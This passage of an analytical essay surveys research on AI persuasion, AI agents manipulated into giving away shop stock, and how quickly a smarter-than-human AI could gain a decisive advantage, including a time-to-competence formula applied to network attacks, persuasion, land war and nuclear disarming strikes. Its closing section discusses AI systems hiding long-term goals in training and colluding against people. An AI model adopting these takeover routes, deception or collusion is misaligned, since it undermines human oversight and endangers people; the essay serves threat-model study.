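Timing could also explain part of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas some covert remarks were weeks old by then. In an earlier trial, they paid the same users to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work when the chatbot doesn't have to bring up the topic itself.

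Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not shown up in the real world. This apparent absence is weak evidence about covert campaigns, since a successful one would be hard to detect, but better evidence about open ones. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, so political campaigns have a strong incentive to use them. But unlike advertisements, chatbots reach only people who choose to talk to them.

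### Shopkeepers and traders

In trade, one side's mistakes directly benefit the other. In 2025 Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in its office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Employees talked the model into discounts and giveaways, and the shop lost money. It did better in a later phase, with newer models and better tools for tracking the business. But determined customers could still ruin such a shop. Reporters in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom persuaded an AI agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

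The customers did not need any experience of running shops. They could keep trying new stories until one worked and then tell their colleagues about it, while the shopkeeper had to resist every attempt. KataGo had the same problem with its attackers. Poor reasoning may not be the main cause of the shopkeeper's losses, though. Developers train these models to be helpful, which is a disadvantage in a job that requires constantly refusing unreasonable requests. A human shopkeeper learns to be suspicious after a few losses, but a model may not remember a trick after the conversation ends unless its tools keep a record.

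Models seem to do better when they bargain with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Agents running on Claude then haggled over the books on their behalf. When Anthropic reran the market with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. This suggests general ability helps in bargaining, although no human traders took part.

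The agents traded well but often lacked information about what their owners wanted. Each employee had also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking matched the owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of this lack of information, not because the agents bargained badly. A friend who had known the employee for years might have done better without being any smarter. Training on published text could not have provided a particular person's reading preferences that summer, but a longer conversation with that person might have.

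## How fast a smarter-than-human AI could gain a decisive advantage

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, concludes that an AI system could plausibly become dominant within days or weeks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. Both works discuss how DeepMind's programs mastered board games, and they disagree mostly about how closely other fields resemble those games.

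### Moves that nobody foresees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that you can't judge a smarter opponent's chances by looking for its winning moves yourself. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a game of chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. You can predict that Carlsen will win without knowing how, and if he makes a move that looks bad to you, the sensible reaction is to look for what you missed.

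A player is called efficient relative to you if you can't predict any of the ways in which the player falls short. An efficient player can still make mistakes. Carlsen makes chess mistakes that the program Stockfish can exploit but an ordinary player can't find. Similarly, aliens with thousands of years more science than we have could not give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but we couldn't say whether their estimate was too high or too low, because they would already have corrected any flaw we could point out.

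The chess analogy is a good reason not to treat our failure to think of a takeover plan as evidence that none exists. But it doesn't show how long a takeover would take, since an AI may need to run experiments and Carlsen needs none to beat you. Whether the stronger player wins also depends on the size of the skill gap and what each side starts with. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this for chess, where they say that a greater gap lets the stronger player give up more pieces. A player can also be far better than you on average and still have weaknesses you can exploit. People beat the Go program KataGo by surrounding its rings of stones, although another program had to find that weakness for them.

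### Copies, records and simulations

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that would make an AI system powerful: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom argues that a system with only the first could use it to acquire the other five. The faster this happened, the less likely a rival project would be at the same stage, so the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone caught up.

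Software can also pool experience in a way people can't. When one copy of a program learns something, its developers can give the lesson to all the others, whereas a surgeon who learns from a mistake has to explain it to colleagues. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that copying could make AI systems far more numerous than people as well as more powerful.

Sotala argues that an AI could get the feedback it needs to build expertise without interacting with the world. Klein and Ericsson both found that human experts rely on detailed mental models of their field, which they build through practice and feedback. This seems to count against a newcomer catching up quickly, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard concluded that an AI would have to interact with the world for a long time to gain knowledge. Sotala replies that chess students get feedback by guessing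 a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then checking the answer. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, guessing each reply before reading it, and could study a vast number of them in parallel. It could also start with software security and mathematics, which need little contact with the outside world, and leave physics until later.

Some had argued that uncertainty about the future builds up so quickly that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that people are near them. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps. In one of his examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to forecast how Poland would change as it moved to a market economy. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than expected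 because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. Adding that factor might have improved the next forecast considerably, and a computer model can include thousands of factors.

Sotala also sees no reason to think that humans are close to the best possible learners, since the size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs limit human intelligence. Even among people in the top 1% of ability, the more able tend to be more successful. In a long-running American study, 3% of those in the top quarter of this group got tenure at a leading university, compared with 0.4% of those in the bottom quarter.

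Sotala draws on research that stresses practice to argue that an AI could gain an advantage quickly. He thinks it could adapt faster than its human opponents, though he doesn't expect it to write a complete plan for conquering the world on its first day.

He found no practical lower limit on the time an AI would need, so a takeover in days or weeks remains possible, but this does not make it likely. Predicting the next line of a recorded argument is also different from learning what would have happened if someone had said something else. He also leaves aside how the other AI systems that would exist by then might detect and respond to a takeover.

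### Learning at the speed of the world

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. In both cases, better software produced better data, which in turn improved the software. But a car that makes a mistake can kill someone, so developers could only gradually move to harder conditions.

Making more copies of an AI system doesn't necessarily solve this. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so the system may have to learn it separately in each workplace, and many organisations won't want to share what it learns. Written records can also be misleading. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it on past cases, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the patients who had the condition. One of the signs it relied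 on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because their software needed far more data than a person does, and there is no reason to assume future AI systems will need that much. Teenagers have already spent years learning how objects and people move, but a general AI system wouldn't start from nothing either.

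However, confirming that a driver is safe can take longer than training it. However efficiently a self-driving car learned, it would have to travel about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before we could be 95% sure, from crash records alone, that it causes fewer than one per 100 million miles. An AI system planning an attack that it could try only once would have a similar problem, since it couldn't test the whole plan in advance.

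The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users of AI will set the pace, and it expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their forecast of decades doesn't cover how quickly a system could gain an advantage in a war. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that a system couldn't remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. But some of those bottlenecks are laws and institutions, which restrain a hacker much less than they restrain a supplier, who may wait years for a hospital to approve a new program.

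Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people using simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction looks doubtful now that bots have almost caught up with professional forecasters. One developer quoted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, though luck could explain that. The second is still largely untested. Claude persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed tests of this kind because people often give to charity of their own accord.

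### Long-term plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science, but argue that its advantage will be smaller in long-term strategy. They reason that complex systems eventually become so unpredictable that a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb. An AI might therefore be a far better engineer than a human but only a slightly better chief executive.

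They also expect long-term strategy to be hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts will survive 100 steps, but only 0.004% will survive 1,000, so the system will have almost no successes to learn from. A company also can't undo a product launch and try again, the way a chess program can take back a move and try another.

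Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence about leaders. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors scored 1.2. If intelligence were the key to leadership, they say, leaders should come from the top 0.1%. But these figures show who gets each job rather than who does it well, and intelligent people may prefer medicine. In the same data, executives of the smallest companies scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so intelligence does seem to go with running a larger company.

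A system could carry out a long campaign in short steps that each leave it with more money, computers or allies, choosing each step after seeing the results of the last. Chaos limits this approach much less than it limits a long plan, because each step needs only a short forecast.

### Positions that nobody can win

Some positions are lost however well you play them. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel points out that a casual chess player would beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. He expects that a top human player with a 30-second head start would also beat a superintelligence at StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies. The AI can think a hundred times faster, but the game runs at the same speed for both players. Hoel compares an AI trying to conquer the world to a StarCraft player who starts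 with one worker on a map full of enemy bases.

Hoel is right that enough material beats any amount of skill, but it is hard to guess how much is enough. With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish easily, while much stronger players need that advantage just to break even in fast games against a program trained to play without its queen. Hoel doesn't test his claim about StarCraft. His lone worker example also ignores that a real system might start with thousands of computers and millions of users, and could recruit allies, as Cortés did. One of Hoel's readers suggested that people might voluntarily hand more and more decisions to AI, in which case it wouldn't have to fight.

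Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that armies learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's surprise attack through the Ardennes in 1940 succeeded, but if the French and British generals had understood it sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AI might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Against a well-prepared defence, an AI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses might still be very heavy.

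Weisiger thinks speed would help less than it seems to, because successful weapons provoke countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. The enemy mainly targets whatever works best, so an army with superb AI would still depend on how quickly factories could replace its losses.

But a better strategist can still exploit the other side's mistakes, because war is not a pure guessing game. Small advantages can also add up. A side with a 60% chance of winning each of 21 independent battles would win most of them about 83% of the time. Real battles are not independent, since an army that loses the first one badly may not be able to fight the second.

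### A model of the time to competence

A simple formula can show where these arguments conflict. The time in days that an AI system needs to match a human expert in a new field is roughly

T = N / (e × k × r) + s × d.

N is the number of trials a human expert needs, and e is the system's sample efficiency compared with a person's. The system runs k copies at once, and each completes r trials per day. Some learning has to happen in s sequential rounds of d days each, because the results of one round determine what to try in the next.

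Suppose that N = 3,000, e = 2, k = 100, r = 1, s = 20 and d = 30. The trials then take 3,000 / 200 = 15 days, and the rounds take 20 × 30 = 600 days. Changing one input at a time gives the following results:

| Change | Trials | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 600 days | 615 days |
| Ten times the sample efficiency | 1.5 days | 600 days | 601.5 days |
| Ten times as many copies | 1.5 days | 600 days | 601.5 days |
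| Half as many rounds | 15 days | 300 days | 315 days |
| Rounds of 3 days instead of 30 | 15 days | 60 days | 75 days |

Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing, where extra processors can't speed up steps that have to run one after another. Here, a system that learned everything from a single trial would still need 600 days.

Intelligence directly increases e. It can also reduce s, since a good reasoner chooses experiments that rule out more possibilities at once. It reduces d only if the system finds a substitute for waiting, such as an accurate simulation or an early sign of the final result. The number of copies depends mostly on computers and money, and the copies help only if they don't all try the same thing.

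Second-hand experience reduces N, the number of trials an AI needs. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, so a model trained on a trillion tokens has taken in 500,000 years' worth. In a field with a good written record, the model may need few further trials. In the newly invented card games, leading models needed only the rules.

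The formula leaves out opponents who adapt, but they hurt the veteran as well as the newcomer. Suppose each lesson about an opponent stays useful for 30 days. A veteran who learns one lesson a day never has more than 30 current ones, and 100 copies of an AI, each learning at the same rate, would together collect that many in about seven hours. The veteran may still know more about how opponents tend to change.

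### Software, persuasion and land war

The next table applies the formula to three fields, with e = 2 in each. The inputs are assumptions rather than measurements, so the differences between rows matter more than the exact totals.

| Contest | N | k | r | s × d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a private copy of a program | 3,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 × 0.1 | 2 days |
| Attack on a defended network | 3,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 × 7 | 70 days |
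| Persuasion, with opinions measured at once | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5 × 1 | 5 days |
| Persuasion, with opinions measured ten months later | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5 × 300 | 1,500 days |
| Land war | 50 | 1 | 1/30 | 6 × 90 | 1,290 days |

For software, 3,000 trials amounts to one serious attempt every working day for twelve years. An attacker with a private copy of the software can make them all in less than an hour, and then needs two days to build on the results. On a defended network, the table assumes the attacker must wait a week between attempts to avoid being noticed. If the defenders change the system during the ten weeks this takes, the attacker may have to repeat some of the rounds.

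The professional canvassers had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The models that beat them at persuasion apparently did not need this practice, so five days is probably an overestimate for immediate effects in text conversations. Lasting effects take longer to test, because a system must wait ten months to see whether it has changed opinions for ten months. It could save most of that time by finding an early sign that predicts the later result. If opinions after three weeks predicted it well enough, five rounds would take 105 days.

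The figures for land war assume one informative battle or realistic exercise a month, and six rounds in which each side produces new equipment and trains people to use it. Greater sample efficiency helps a lot because trials are scarce and copies can't fight extra battles. Raising e from 2 to 10 reduces the total from 1,290 days to 690. An accurate simulation could replace most of the trials, but not the 540 days of production and training. More factories might shorten that time, but that would be an advantage in technology and numbers.

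These totals are how long it takes to reach a human expert's level. A system that keeps learning at the same rate will surpass that level, but that doesn't mean it will win the war.

### From one field to a decisive advantage

A system could be the best hacker in the world and still be far from a decisive strategic advantage, which means being able to overcome all opposition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the holder must also be able to keep its position indefinitely, and concludes that it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible.

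*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a country that built human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and that in some cases AI might cost more than other ways of doing the same job. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary leads from those that reinforce themselves. A lead might reinforce itself if profits from AI paid for more computers, which then earned more profits.

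The chance of a successful takeover depends heavily on whether the fields are steps in one plan or alternative routes to the same goal. If a takeover needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it succeeds 33% of the time. If there are five independent routes, each with only a 20% chance, at least one succeeds 67% of the time. Sceptics tend to imagine the first situation, while people who expect a fast takeover tend to imagine the second. A system that could choose its route would probably avoid land war, but its opponents could still use force against its computers.

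Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to avoid. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive even against a nuclear power. The leading side might disable its opponent's missiles with a cyberattack, or build robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for each missile. Weisiger considers a disarming strike almost unthinkable for rational leaders, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one that gets through may do intolerable damage.

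Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The attacker has only a 13% chance of stopping them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.995% chance of stopping each one. But the chances would not be independent if all the warheads relied on one command system, which is why a cyberattack worries people more than interceptors do. Hiding could also become easier or harder. In a RAND report on AI and warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding against finding as one of four basic military competitions that AI could reshape.

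Even total victory on the battlefield may not bring control. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. An AI system with enough robots might not need a population's cooperation, but it would first have to get them built.

### Opponents with their own AI

Chess players may not consult a computer during a game, but no such rule applies in war or business. Barak and Edelman therefore think the relevant contest is between an AI system with long-term goals and people who have AI tools for shorter tasks, such as finding flaws in their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, saying that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. They concede that in chess the human on such a team can do little better than follow the computer's advice. In a field like that, people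 would be about as strong as the AI on their side.

The outcome would then depend on the leader's advantage over the next-best AI rather than over unaided people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, divide AI progress into numbered levels. A system at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29.

Rivals could stay close to the leader by stealing its model, training their own on its answers, or sabotaging the data centres where it is working on the next one. AI companies are usually put at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level can stop the most determined governments. Better AI might also improve security, so theft may not stay this easy. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer human-level AI if China builds it first.

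How much a lead is worth depends on the pace of progress. A six-month lead means a system 1.4 times as capable if capabilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, would therefore make the same lead far more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a country would be more likely to lose control of its AI in such an explosion, and so less likely to gain a decisive advantage from it. But this doesn't make the AI itself any less likely to gain one.

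The disagreement became more specific after Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems with goals of their own may kill everyone by 2030. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario underestimates defence. He writes that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could equip buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters to protect people from engineered germs.

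In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a friendly AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared in time. But he thinks a system six months behind would probably lose, because the leader could sabotage its preparations or find an attack the trailing system hadn't considered. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another. The researcher Tom Davidson replies that a six-month delay seems acceptable when large physical projects take years.

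By the formula above, both could be right about different fields. If a field takes 15 days to learn, a follower who is 180 days behind hasn't started when the leader finishes. If it takes 600 days, the follower has done 70% of the work by then. The leader is still the only one with the finished weapon for 180 days, unless the follower saves time by copying the results. Six months might be long enough to break into most of the world's networks but not to build an army.

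All this assumes that the second-best AI is on humanity's side. An early commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* raises the possibility that a system might hide a long-term goal and do well in training so that its developers don't change it. Tools that seemed safe could then be unreliable allies. In the discussion of Buterin's response, Lukas Finnveden predicts that several superintelligences with their own goals would probably cooperate against people and divide the gains.

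Another participant suggests that one of three AI systems might do better by siding with humanity than by allying with the other two, if people offered it 80% of all future resources instead of the third it would get from the alliance. Thane Ruthenis objects that people could not enforce such a deal once the AI no longer needed them. Cortés's allies had the same problem after they helped him take Tenochtitlan.
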